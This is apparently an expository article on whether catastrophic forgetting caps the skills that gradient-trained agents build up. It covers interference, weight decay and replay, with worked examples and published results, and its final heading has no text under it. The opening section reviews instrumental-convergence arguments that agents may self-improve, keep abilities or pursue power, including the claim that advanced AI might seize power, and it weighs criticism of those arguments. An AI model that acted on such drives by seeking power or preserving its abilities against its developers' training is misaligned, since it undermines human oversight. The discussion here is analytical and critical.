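# Does catastrophic forgetting limit the skills that gradient-trained agents accumulate?

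## Why an agent might accumulate skills, and how forgetting could limit it

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, rapid drop in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks when the network trains on new ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. Many artificial agents go through several rounds of training, so an agent that learned to write database queries in the first round may no longer be able to write them after the third.

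A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a page of text, into an output, such as the next word or the next action. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the network's weights. Large language models have billions of them, and together they fix which output follows from which input. Gradient descent is the usual way to set them. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a loss L (a number that is high when the outputs are bad), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers L:

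θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, η for the step size, and ∇L(θ) for the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss changes with each weight. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the agent's own attempts at a task, and the loss comes from the rewards those attempts earned.

A gradient-trained agent acts in an environment using a network trained by gradient descent. A skill is an ability to do some family of tasks to a given standard. The same weights usually serve many skills, and they contain no list of those skills. An unused skill is one the agent acquired earlier that current training neither requires nor rewards. For example, an agent that has learned to write database queries may never write one while training on web research, so query-writing is an unused skill during that training. Reading is still in use because the agent reads text at every step.

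### The case for accumulating skills

Work on instrumental goals, meaning things worth having as a means to something else, suggests one reason an agent might build up abilities it has no present use for. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something counteracts the tendency. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a presentation of that paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient or speeds up its own learning, it plays better in every later game. The same reasoning would apply to almost any other goal.

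In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the general claim its standard name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of these things doesn't mention skills by name, but two items come close: cognitive enhancement and better technology, which for a software agent includes more efficient algorithms.

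The other half of the argument is uncertainty. Suppose an agent will need a skill with probability p, gains g from having it when the need arises, and pays c to keep it in the meantime. Keeping it is worthwhile when

p × g > c

If an agent has a 2% chance of meeting a contract in German and would gain 100 units from being able to read it, it should give up as many as 2 units to keep its German. General abilities such as planning or searching for information tend to be worth more by this calculation, because so many possible tasks use them that the chance of needing them is close to 1. Bostrom notes a similar result for information. In standard formal models, its value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore it, and is zero if it will never affect a decision.

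Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves more generally that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose a situation with more options. He models the agent's situation as a decision tree in which each strategy yields a lottery, or probability distribution over final outcomes, and he draws the goals without favouring any outcome over another. One situation has more options than a second if it offers every lottery the second offers and some others besides. The result holds because extra lotteries can never lower the best available result, and for some goals they raise it. A skill fits this pattern if the agent can decline to use it, because the agent can still do everything it could do without the skill.

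Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, bring the same idea inside the agent. They propose that an agent should manage its store of knowledge, Z, so as to maximise a quantity they call representational empowerment. It is the largest achievable mutual information between the changes the agent could make to the store, ω, and the store that results, Z′:

I(Z′; ω | Z) = H(Z′ | Z) − H(Z′ | Z, ω)

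H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of possibilities is. The first term is large when the agent could rework its store into many different forms, and the second is small when each change has a predictable effect. One example is an agent that learns melodies. It keeps short reusable programs for repeating a pattern or playing an arpeggio, and combines them to build a new tune, while a less prepared agent would build the tune note by note. The scheme penalizes memory use and allows pruning, so even here the aim is a useful store rather than the largest possible one.

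### How strong the reason is

Philosophers have criticized instrumental convergence, mostly because of its role in arguments that advanced AI would seize power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's statement combines, that certain things would help with many goals and that agents will pursue those things. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that a result about most conceivable goals is weak evidence about a particular agent, whose goals come from its training. He argues mainly against the claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity, and his argument does not refute the far weaker claim that an agent has some reason to keep its abilities. But his distinction also applies to skills, since an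 agent may not try to keep a useful skill, and may fail if it does try.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which bears more directly on skills, also gives an imaginary superintelligence random desires. Gallow finds that it tends to favour choices that leave it more options later. In one of his cases, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Waiting is more likely to be the better choice, since today's prize would have to beat every later one. With ten prizes and no reason to favour any of them, that happens one time in ten. But Gallow finds no similar tendency to favour cognitive enhancement. When their desires follow a normal distribution, his random agents somewhat prefer acts with more predictable outcomes, and the effects of enhancing one's own mind are hard to predict.

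Acquiring skills also has drawbacks, which weaken the argument. Tarsney concedes that real options rarely nest as neatly as his theorem requires, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. An hour spent learning German can't be spent learning chemistry. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and that an agent may prefer to know less if storing or processing information takes many resources. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. *Selective Forgetting* (2026), which presents a memory system for language-model agents, similarly concludes from research on human and machine memory that good memory retains information selectively.

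These objections apply more strongly to acquiring a skill than to keeping one, because acquiring it takes time and effort that the agent could use elsewhere. Once the agent has the skill, even a small chance of needing it later justifies keeping it if storage takes few resources. The argument for accumulation therefore supports only a modest claim, that an agent has a reason to keep its existing skills if it is unsure what it will face and can keep them easily. This reason is stronger for general skills than for narrow ones.

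### From a reason to the weights

An agent with that reason to keep a skill could still lose it, because the training process determines what stays in its weights. The update rule above has no term for the agent's goals or for tasks outside the current batch, so gradient descent will take a step that improves web research even if the step damages query-writing. Omohundro's chess robot edits its own software after careful deliberation, but a gradient-trained agent's weights usually change under a procedure that its developers chose and run, so the agent may have no way to protect the skill.

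Forgetting might therefore cap the number of skills such an agent builds up. That conclusion is an inference, which joins the work on instrumental goals to the work on continual training. For the cap to be real, four things must hold together:

1. Later training has to damage unused skills. Two skills can share weights without harm if the changes that one needs leave the other's outputs alone.
2. Nothing may keep the skills in practice. Developers can mix old examples into new training, and an agent may exercise an old skill in the course of a new task. Either counts as rehearsal.
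3. Regaining a skill has to be expensive. If ten minutes of training brings back what originally took a week, the loss is a nuisance and hardly a limit.
4. The skill must not exist in usable form outside the weights, for instance as written instructions or a saved program that the agent can load.

A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose each round of training adds n skills and destroys a fraction q of the stock K built up before it:

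K(t+1) = (1 − q) × K(t) + n

If an agent gains n skills each round and loses a fraction q of its old ones, its stock of skills grows towards a ceiling of n/q. With five new skills a round and a 10% loss, the ceiling is 50. If rehearsal protects four-fifths of the old skills, the effective loss drops to 2% and the ceiling rises to 250. If q is zero, there is no ceiling. Real loss rates will vary with the content of the new training, but in this model small differences in the rate lead to large differences in the stock over many rounds.

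*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) studies agents that revise their own workflows, tools, memories or model weights without human help. It reports that repeated updates towards new tasks erode earlier abilities, whichever of the four the agent revises. This complicates the fourth condition, because an agent that can rewrite its notes can also ruin them. The paper also reports that constraining updates to preserve old capabilities substantially reduces the erosion, so the erosion looks more like a result of careless updating than a fixed limit.

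### Frozen weights and continuing training

An agent whose weights have stopped changing does not forget in the sense discussed here. Many deployed language models work this way, using the same weights for the thousandth job as for the first. Such an agent can still lose track of information during a job. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which classifies the ways agents fail on long tasks, applies the term "catastrophic forgetting" to a web agent that stops enforcing an instruction such as "new only" as the interaction goes on. In such cases, the instruction has often dropped out of the agent's context, the text that the network currently takes as input. If the instruction is put back, the agent can follow it again without any training.

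Freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting, but it also prevents the network from gaining new skills in its weights. Training that adds skills can also remove old ones. Any forgetting would therefore appear across successive versions of a model, each trained from the one before, as when a developer takes a finished language model and trains it further on dialogue, then on code, then on the use of a web browser. If a later version loses a skill, the developer can return to a saved earlier version that still has it. But that version will lack the newer skills, and using it when needed amounts to storing the old skill outside the current weights.

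### What it means to lose a skill

A fall in test scores can reflect three states of the network. The agent may have shifted to another default behaviour, in which case a clearer request or a worked example in the prompt brings the skill back. The skill may instead be inaccessible, meaning that no ordinary prompt elicits it, but its basis is still in the weights and brief retraining can restore it. In both cases the skill is hidden. The skill is erased only when its basis is gone and relearning it takes as much training as learning it the first time. Only erasure clearly satisfies the third condition, and a test score alone is not enough to tell it apart from the other two states.

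Researchers who study sequential training commonly record results in an accuracy table. The entry a(i,j) is the score on task j after training on task i, where the tasks come in order from 1 to T. Forgetting on task j is the drop from the score just after training on it to the score at the end:

F(j) = a(j,j) − a(T,j)

With made-up scores for an agent that trains on three tasks in turn, the table might look like this:

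| After training on | Database queries | Web research | Code repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Database queries | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| 2. Web research | 60% | 85% | 15% |
| 3. Code repair | 40% | 75% | 80% |

Forgetting is 90 − 40 = 50 points for database queries and 85 − 75 = 10 points for web research. For code repair it is zero by definition, because no training came after it.

An average score can also hide losses. If an agent stops solving ten problems and starts solving ten others, F(j) is zero. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) therefore examines individual training runs. In one, it trains a small language model for 500 steps of reinforcement learning on questions that require search, and evaluates a copy saved every five steps, for 100 copies in total. It reports a gap in capability that persists across the copies, and cites earlier work on mathematical reasoning in which scores for this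 kind of forgetting ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. Such counts can overstate forgetting. If each copy gives one randomly sampled answer, a question that the model gets right only 5% of the time has a better than 99% chance of being answered correctly at least once in 100 tries, so a later failure on that question may be due to chance.

Savings, the share of the original training cost that relearning spares, measures what the accuracy table leaves out:

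savings = 1 − (cost of relearning ÷ cost of original learning)

Initial learning and relearning have to be measured to the same score and in the same unit, such as training steps. Suppose the agent in the table first needed 1,000 steps to reach 90% on database queries. If it gets back to 90% in 100 steps, savings are 0.9, and the 50-point drop was mostly a loss of access to the skill. If it needs 950 steps, savings are 0.05, and the skill was nearly erased, even though forgetting is still 50 points.

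Savings can be high even if the old skill was lost, because training on web research and code repair may have made the network faster at learning database queries. Training a comparison network on only the two later tasks shows how large this effect is. If that network then needs 400 steps to reach 90% on queries, general improvement accounts for 600 of the 900 steps saved, and only the other 300 are evidence that some of the original skill remained.

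## How later training damages an unused skill

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 addition sums containing a one, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on 17 sums containing a two. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% five rounds later, and to 0% by round 15. The sums 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 belonged to both sets, but the network got much worse at even these in the early rounds.

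McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory. Volunteers learned to answer nonsense syllables with adjectives, for instance "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave their network two lists of this kind, plus an extra input indicating which list a question came from. After an amount of new training at which people still remembered about half of the old pairs, the network remembered almost none, and its answers to old questions looked like answers from the new list. The network learned both lists easily when it trained on them together, so it had enough weights for both, and the damage came from the order of training. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the network's size and learning rate, giving it extra practice on the old list, and freezing some of its weights,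 but none of these changes helped enough.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in networks that learn to reproduce their input. These networks can model recognition because they should reproduce a familiar item almost unchanged, but not an unfamiliar one. When Ratcliff presented items one after another, as a person might study a list, the networks rapidly forgot items they had learned well. Unlike people, they also did not get steadily better at telling old items from new ones with further study, and sometimes got worse.

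Researchers soon traced the forgetting to overlap between the hidden units that different inputs activate. Hidden units are the intermediate values a network computes between its input and its output. In ordinary networks each input activates many hidden units and each unit responds to many inputs, so training on a new item changes weights that old items also depend on. Networks with less overlap forget less. In ALCOVE, a model of the period, each hidden unit responds only to inputs near its own position, so most training on new items has little effect on old ones. Widening the range of inputs that each unit responds to increases interference. But networks also generalize through overlap, because what they learn about one input carries over to similar ones, and networks with little overlap tend to do worse on inputs they have never seen.

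In 1993, McRae and Hetherington eliminated catastrophic interference in a network's later learning by first training it on a random sample from a highly regular domain. This worked because the new items resembled those it had already been trained on. Most current language-model agents also start from an extensively trained network, so the addition experiment probably overstates how fast they would forget.

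### What one training step does to another task

Suppose an agent has skill A and is now training on task B. Each task has its own loss, L_A and L_B. If one gradient-descent step on B, with a small step size η, moves the weights from θ to θ′, the loss on A changes by approximately

L_A(θ′) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_A(θ) · ∇L_B(θ)

The dot on the right means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, training on either task mostly moves the weights the same way, so practising B also improves A. If it is negative, practising B makes A worse. If it is zero, a small step on B leaves A unchanged, even if both tasks use every weight in the network, because the helpful and harmful changes cancel.

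Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that moves the weights along a rescaled running average of recent gradients and also shrinks them slightly at every step. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) adapts the same formula to this case by replacing B's gradient with the full AdamW step. The formula is a sum with one term per weight, so it shows which individual weight changes would raise the loss on the old data, and the paper's training method leaves those changes out.

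Once training on A has finished, A's gradient is close to zero, and the formula predicts almost no harm from a single step in any direction. The harm then comes from the next term in the approximation. If θ* is the point where A's training ended and Δ is the total movement since then,

L_A(θ* + Δ) − L_A(θ*) ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, which describes the loss's curvature. If the weights don't interact, the right-hand side is the sum of ½hΔ² over all the weights, where h is each weight's own curvature. Moving a weight with a curvature of 100 by 0.1 raises the loss on A by 0.5, while moving a weight with a curvature of 0.01 by the same amount raises it by 0.00005. Penalties that protect old skills use the same expression, with an estimate of each weight's importance in place of h.

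A network with far more weights than its tasks need has many directions in which the loss on an earlier task A is nearly flat. Training on a later task B could in principle move the weights only in those directions, but plain gradient descent does nothing to ensure this. The harm to A grows with the square of the distance the weights move. Ten equal steps in one direction do a hundred times the damage of a single step, so a short run on B may leave A almost intact while a long one ruins it. Test scores can make this decline look more sudden than it is. An agent that picks its most probable answer keeps a perfect score while the probability it assigns to the right answers falls, and it starts to fail only when a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one.

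### A network with two weights

A network with two weights can show interference. For weights (w₁, w₂) and input (x₁, x₂), its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. Task B has the input (cos t, sin t) and the target 0, where t is the angle between the two inputs. The inputs are identical when t is 0 degrees and use separate weights when t is 90 degrees.

Starting from (0, 0), training on A leads to the weights (1, 0). The network's output on B is then cos t, when it should be 0. B's gradient always points along B's input, so training on B can move the weights only in that direction, and it stops once the output on B reaches 0:

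(1, 0) − cos t × (cos t, sin t) = (sin² t, −sin t cos t)

The output on A is the first of these two numbers, sin² t. At 90 degrees it is still 1, so nothing is forgotten. At 60 degrees it is 0.75, and at 45 degrees 0.5. Another pair of weights, (1, −cos t/sin t), would solve both tasks exactly at any of these angles. Gradient descent doesn't reach those weights because it ends at the solution for B nearest its starting point. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) builds a general theory on that fact, treating training on each new task as a projection of the weights onto that task's set of solutions.

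The same reasoning gives a rate of loss for a long series of unrelated tasks. Let the network have d weights, and let each new task have an input in a random direction and a target of 0. Learning the task removes the part of the weights that lies along its input. A random direction contains on average a fraction 1/d of any other direction, so the expected output on A after n new tasks is

(1 − 1/d)ⁿ

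In a network with d weights, half of the expected output on task A is left after about 0.69d later tasks, or 693 tasks for a network of 1,000 weights. After 999 tasks only 37% is left, even though some setting of the 1,000 weights would fit A and all 999 others exactly. If the later tasks had random targets with an average of zero, the expected output on A would be the same, but the actual output would vary around it.

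In the earlier model of an agent's stock of skills, a loss of 1/d per task and a gain of one skill per task put the ceiling at d skills, which is hardly a limit for a network with billions of weights. But real tasks overlap far more than random directions do. Database queries and web research, for example, both involve reading English and following instructions. A real skill also covers many inputs, whereas A has only one.

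The linear model also leaves out much of what a deep network does. Its inputs are fixed, while a deep network learns an internal description of each input, and training on B can change the description that A relies on, which makes forgetting worse. But hidden units can be active for one kind of input and inactive for another, which lets a deep network store B in weights that have little effect on A. The linear model also trains on every task until the error is zero, while developers often stop much sooner.

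### Which new tasks do the most damage

In the two-weight example, forgetting gets steadily worse as the inputs become more alike, but experiments with real networks have often found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on one task after another, using labelled sets of small photographs. In one experiment, they made the second task by blending the images and labels of the first task with those of a very different one, in varying proportions. The network forgot the first task most when the blend was intermediate, and less when the second task was almost entirely old or almost entirely new.

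Their explanation starts from a simplified network whose internal features stay fixed after the first task, so that only the last layer of weights continues to learn. A training step on a new image x′ then changes the output on an old image x in proportion to the overlap of their features:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ g(x) g(x′)

Here g(x) is the strength of a feature in image x, and the sum runs over all the features. In the two-weight example, this overlap is cos t. With no overlap, the new training cannot change the old outputs. With complete overlap and the same labels, the second task is more practice on the first. With partial overlap, the new training changes the old outputs and can make them less accurate.

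The two-weight network can produce the same pattern with different targets. Suppose the weights (0, 1) are correct for both tasks, so that A's target is 0 and B's is sin t. The untrained network, with weights of zero, already answers A correctly. Training on B then moves its output on A to sin t × cos t. The table compares the resulting error on A with the error in the original example.

| Angle between the inputs | Error on A, original targets | Error on A, one rule fits both |
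| --- | --- | --- |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 10° | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Training on similar inputs does no harm if they require similar outputs. In the original example, similar inputs require opposite outputs, and the weights that satisfy both tasks have to grow very large as the angle between the inputs shrinks. By this reasoning, an agent that has learned one dialect of a query language is more likely to lose that skill by training on a second dialect with conflicting rules than by training on chemistry.

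How similar two tasks are to a network also depends on its earlier training. Ramasesh and colleagues ran two experiments with seemingly contradictory results. When a network had learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, training on a second pair of objects did less damage than training on a pair of animals. But when a network had learned two animals and two objects together, training on two new objects damaged its ability to recognize the old objects more than the old animals. They point out that the first network's training had not required it to represent animals and objects differently, so the animals still overlapped with what it knew. The second network had learned to separate them, which protected its ability to recognize the old animals. Adding a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task had a similar protective effect.

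They got a similar result when they changed only part of a task. They trained a network to recognize six broad groups, including small mammals, medium mammals, large carnivores and vehicles. They then replaced the foxes, porcupines, hamsters and mice in the small and medium mammal groups with other species and resumed training. Of the four groups whose images they had not replaced, the network's performance fell most on large carnivores. An agent may therefore be most likely to lose skills that are similar to the new training but not included in it.

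Training on the second task changed the layers nearest the output a lot and those nearest the input only a little. When Ramasesh and colleagues reset the later layers to their values from before that training, the network regained much of its accuracy on the first task. This held for three network designs, though all were image classifiers and small by current standards.

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) separates two kinds of task similarity that image experiments tend to mix. A "student" network learns to imitate one "teacher" network with fixed weights, and then another. The experimenters can make the teachers alike in the features they compute from the input, in how they turn those features into an output, or in both. When the features are similar, intermediate task similarity again causes the most forgetting. More generally, the two kinds of similarity interact,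 and their effect on forgetting changes as training goes on.

*Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) points to a simpler relationship between task similarity and forgetting. It studies networks that see each example only once and proves, for a class of well-behaved losses, an upper limit on forgetting that never falls as the best weights for two tasks move further apart. Experiments with small neural networks on image tasks are broadly consistent with the theory's account of similarity. The result does not refute the earlier findings, because, as Cao and colleagues note, an upper limit of this form can't show a peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity. The proofs also define forgetting as distance from the old best weights, and by the curvature formula a long move in a flat direction may leave the old task's loss unchanged.

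Evidence on similarity from reinforcement learning is more limited. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a map in as few steps as possible, then trained them on an altered version and tested them on the original. The agents had 2,500 practice runs on each map, and Graham ran 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity. In some trials the number of steps on the original map changed by thousands, but similarity had no statistically significant effect of its own. The agents stored what they learned in a table rather than a neural network. The table had a separate entry for each choice at each junction and no shared features, so training on the second map could damage only the entries it reused. Graham also counted any change in the number of steps as forgetting, including improvements. The study therefore does not establish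 whether the pattern found in image classifiers holds for agents with neural networks.

### What theory proves for linear regression

For linear models, we can say exactly when forgetting happens. Evron and colleagues assume that one set of weights of limited size fits every task, as in the right-hand column of the table. They measure forgetting as the squared error averaged over all tasks seen so far, scaled so that its largest possible value is 1. With two tasks, forgetting is zero for every choice of targets if and only if every angle between the tasks' inputs is 0 or 90 degrees (tasks with many inputs have several such angles).

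If the model learns A and then B and repeats the pair, so that it has trained k times in all, then in the worst case forgetting at an angle θ is

½ (cos² θ)ᵏ⁻¹ (1 − cos² θ)

After one pass (k = 2), the expression peaks at 45 degrees, with a value of 0.125. After ten passes (k = 20), it peaks at about 13 degrees, with a value of 0.009. So the level of similarity that does the most harm depends on how often the tasks are repeated. Very similar tasks do little damage at first, but repetition repairs that damage slowly because each step towards the shared solution is small.

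With more tasks, the outcome depends heavily on whether old ones return. Evron and colleagues construct sequences in which each task appears only once and the model forgets nearly everything, with forgetting getting arbitrarily close to 1 as the sequence gets longer. This happens even though one solution would fit all the tasks perfectly. It also shows that a model can forget severely when tasks change gradually. Each task in these sequences closely resembles the one before it, which keeps the weights far from the shared solution, and most of the early tasks are almost unrelated to the last.

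If the tasks recur, forgetting must approach zero as training continues. For T tasks in a fixed cycle, it is at most T²/√k after k rounds of training. If the tasks come in random order, its expected value is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights and r is the average number of dimensions that a task constrains. When d − r is 100, this bound falls to 0.1 after 9,000 rounds. These guarantees don't cover an unused skill, because its task doesn't come back. However, the worst case is a deliberate construction, and ordinary sequences of tasks may cause far less forgetting.

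### Decay without a competing task

An unused skill could also fade with no interference from a new task. Most large networks train with weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step, in addition to the step for the current task:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

The decay setting λ controls how strong the effect is. If a weight serves a skill that is in use, the gradient pushes it back whenever the shrinkage starts to raise the loss. A weight that serves only an unused skill gets no such push, and it halves every

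ln 2 ÷ (ηλ)

steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, which are ordinary values for training a language model from scratch, the half-life is about 23,000 steps. Models trained for a million steps could lose a great deal that way. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which is more typical of reinforcement learning on a finished language model, it is about 7 million steps. A run of 1,000 steps at that rate shrinks an unused weight by only 0.01%. If such a run destroys a skill, weight decay is very unlikely to be the cause.

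*Learning to Forget* (2026) treats weight decay itself as a forgetting mechanism. It argues that a single decay rate suits continual learning badly, because some weights hold knowledge that stays valid while others track things that change quickly. The usual fixed rate shrinks weights regardless of whether the skills they support might be useful later. The paper proposes FADE, which learns a separate decay rate for each weight.

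Normalization makes the effect of decay weaker than the half-life suggests. Most modern networks rescale the values passing between their layers to a standard size. If a layer produces the values (3, 4), which have length 5, rescaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If decay halves all of the layer's weights, the layer produces (1.5, 2), which rescales to the same values. Uniform shrinkage in such a layer therefore has no direct effect on what the network does. Indirectly, it makes the layer easier for new training to overwrite, because a step of a given size changes the direction of small weights more than that of large ones.

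But the protection fails when the shrinkage is uneven. If current training keeps restoring the 3 while the unused 4 falls to 2, the rescaled values become (0.83, 0.55), and the unused part loses influence relative to the rest. Weights whose outputs the network never rescales don't have this protection.

### How fast language models forget their training text

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured forgetting during pretraining, a language model's first training on general text. They inserted test questions into the training text, some as many as 144 times, and compared the model's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on similar ones it had never seen. The gap shows how well the model remembers the inserted questions.

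A model with 124 million weights scored 96% on questions it had seen 144 times, spread through a training run of standard length, and 42% on unseen ones. In a longer run, Bordt and colleagues put all the repeated questions into one early stretch and then continued with ordinary text. After 2.5 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words), the model still did better on every group of repeated questions than on unseen ones. After about 12 billion, this advantage had disappeared, even for questions it had seen 144 times.

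They also tested OLMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. Training it four times on a set of test questions partway through pretraining raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points. After another 25,000 steps of ordinary pretraining, 87% of that gain had disappeared. If the decline was exponential, the gain halved roughly every 8,500 steps, compared with every 23,000 steps for weight decay alone at the settings above.

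That fits their wider analysis. Bordt and colleagues calculate how much of each early update survives the decay in all the steps that follow it:

(1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − ηₙλ)

Here η₁ to ηₙ are the learning rates of the later steps. The models forgot faster than this product shrank, so decay limits how long a training example's effect can last, but something else usually removes it sooner. Interference is the obvious candidate, because their experiments also showed that forgetting depends on exposure to new text. They infer from published training settings that many language models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the text from the start of their training.

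*The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) tracks a model's loss on individual batches of training text as training continues, and finds that models retain late batches better than early ones. Training runs usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which slows both interference and decay, and models did not lastingly retain batches from before that reduction. The paper's proposed optimizer keeps a second, slower running average of old gradients. With it, the loss on a batch kept falling for many steps after the model saw it, while with AdamW the loss rose sooner. The rate of forgetting therefore depends partly on the training algorithm, even when the tasks and the network stay the same.

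Bordt and colleagues also found that models remembered questions best when the repetitions were spread throughout training, even better than when they all came near the end. An agent's general skills are more like those questions than like a passage it saw once, because ordinary text keeps exercising them. When the models forgot the inserted questions, their accuracy fell only to the level of questions they had never seen, so they had lost the memorized answers but kept the general ability to answer such questions.

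## Replay, mixed training and protected weights

Ordinary training damages an unused skill because the loss has no term for it. Rehearsal, or replay, adds one. The developer stores some examples of the old task, or has the network generate them, and mixes them into each batch with the new ones. If a share r of the examples is old, gradient descent follows

(1 − r) × ∇L_B(θ) + r × ∇L_A(θ)

At first A's gradient is close to zero, so the old examples barely affect training. Once the weights have moved by Δ, the gradient is about HΔ, where H is again the curvature of A's loss, and training on the old examples pulls the weights back. The pull is strongest in the directions where movement raises A's loss the most, so even a small share of old examples can protect a skill.

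### Alternating between two tasks

In the two-weight network, training on A and then on B leaves an error of cos² t on A, where t is the angle between the two inputs. If training now returns to A, it restores the first weight to 1 but leaves the second at −sin t cos t, where B's training put it. The output on B, which should be 0, is then

cos t − sin² t cos t = cos³ t

After the second round of training on A, the error on B is cos³ t, down from cos t after the first. The second round on B therefore has less to correct, and it leaves an error of cos⁴ t on A. Each time training returns to A, the error on A is cos² t times what it was at the previous return. The weights approach (1, −cos t/sin t), which solves both tasks.

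At 60 degrees, the errors on successive returns are 0.25, 0.06 and 0.02. At 10 degrees they are 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91, and the error takes 23 returns to fall below 0.5. Evron and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks with many inputs. Their upper limit on the distance to the shared solution is multiplied by cos² t each cycle, where t is now the smallest nonzero angle between the tasks. If A and B require different answers to the same input, no shared solution exists, and the weights swing back and forth for as long as training alternates.

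Putting both tasks in every batch avoids much of the swing in error. At 45 degrees, with equal shares of each task and small steps, the error on A rises to about 0.2 and then falls to zero, whereas training on B alone would raise it to 0.5.

### Replay in a game-playing agent

In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues tested rehearsal on an agent that learned three tasks in three-dimensional game environments, one after another in a repeating cycle. Their method, CLEAR, trains the agent on equal parts new experience and stored experience from its earlier play. It also penalizes changes in how likely the agent is to choose each action in the stored situations, measured by the KL divergence between its past and present action probabilities.

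The table gives the average reward over the whole of training, which falls if the agent forgets a task between visits.

| Training method | Exploring | Collecting | Keys and doors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, tasks in turn | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| The same with CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR without the penalty | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |

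Shrinking the store to a random sample of 5 million frames from a run of 900 million led to only slightly more forgetting. Rolnick and colleagues also introduced a fourth task at different points in the cycle, and the agent learned it equally well whether it appeared early or late. An agent trained only on stored experience did worse on the fourth task the later it appeared, because by then the store held mostly experience from other tasks.

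### How much rehearsal a language model needs

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower set of examples. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, including emails, computer code and court opinions. Across 1,500 runs, they varied the share of general pretraining text in the fine-tuning data from 0 to 5%. A 1% share prevented most of the forgetting and barely affected performance on the new text.

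They also found a formula that predicts how much the loss on general text rises:

rise in loss = A × D^β ÷ ((1 + B × r) × N)^α + E

D is the amount of new text, N is the number of weights, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new text and decreases with model size. In this formula, mixing in old text has the same effect as enlarging the model. For a set of mathematics problems, B is 9,135, so a 1% share of old text is equivalent to making the model 92 times larger, which divides the first term by about 28. For Wikipedia, which is much closer to the general text, B is 287 and a 1% share only halves that term. The constant E, about 0.05, remains in either case. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate than the one pretraining ended with.

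In one of these runs, 1% was only about 600,000 tokens. But the old text had to be varied. When Bethune and colleagues limited its supply so that passages repeated many times, the model began to memorize them and its loss on other general text rose.

Larger adaptations seem to need a larger share of old text. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, adapted models of 4 to 35 billion weights to legal text or to German. When a 12-billion-weight model learned legal text with a 10% share of old text, its loss on general text still rose by 0.125. Higher shares, up to 32%, reduced forgetting but left the models worse at the new material. The amount of new text may explain much of the difference from Bethune and colleagues' results. They used at most 30 million tokens of it, and their formula predicts more forgetting as that amount grows.

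Thede and colleagues therefore let the share of old text vary. Their method scores each old example by how much its loss has risen since adaptation began, and each new example by how much its loss exceeds that of a specialist model already trained on the new text. The highest-scoring examples go into the next batch. Every old example starts with a score of zero, so training begins almost entirely with new text, and old text enters as the model starts to forget it. On legal text, the method reduced the rise in loss from 0.125 to 0.071, with no less learning than under the fixed 10% share. The drop on multiple-choice tests shrank from 6.7 to 4.9 points.

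The adaptive method also largely evened out forgetting across kinds of text. With a fixed share, the model still forgot the same kinds most as it did without replay. The adaptive method requires training the specialist model and making an extra pass to score the candidates. It also can't detect damage to a skill that no example in the old text exercises.

### What rehearsal costs

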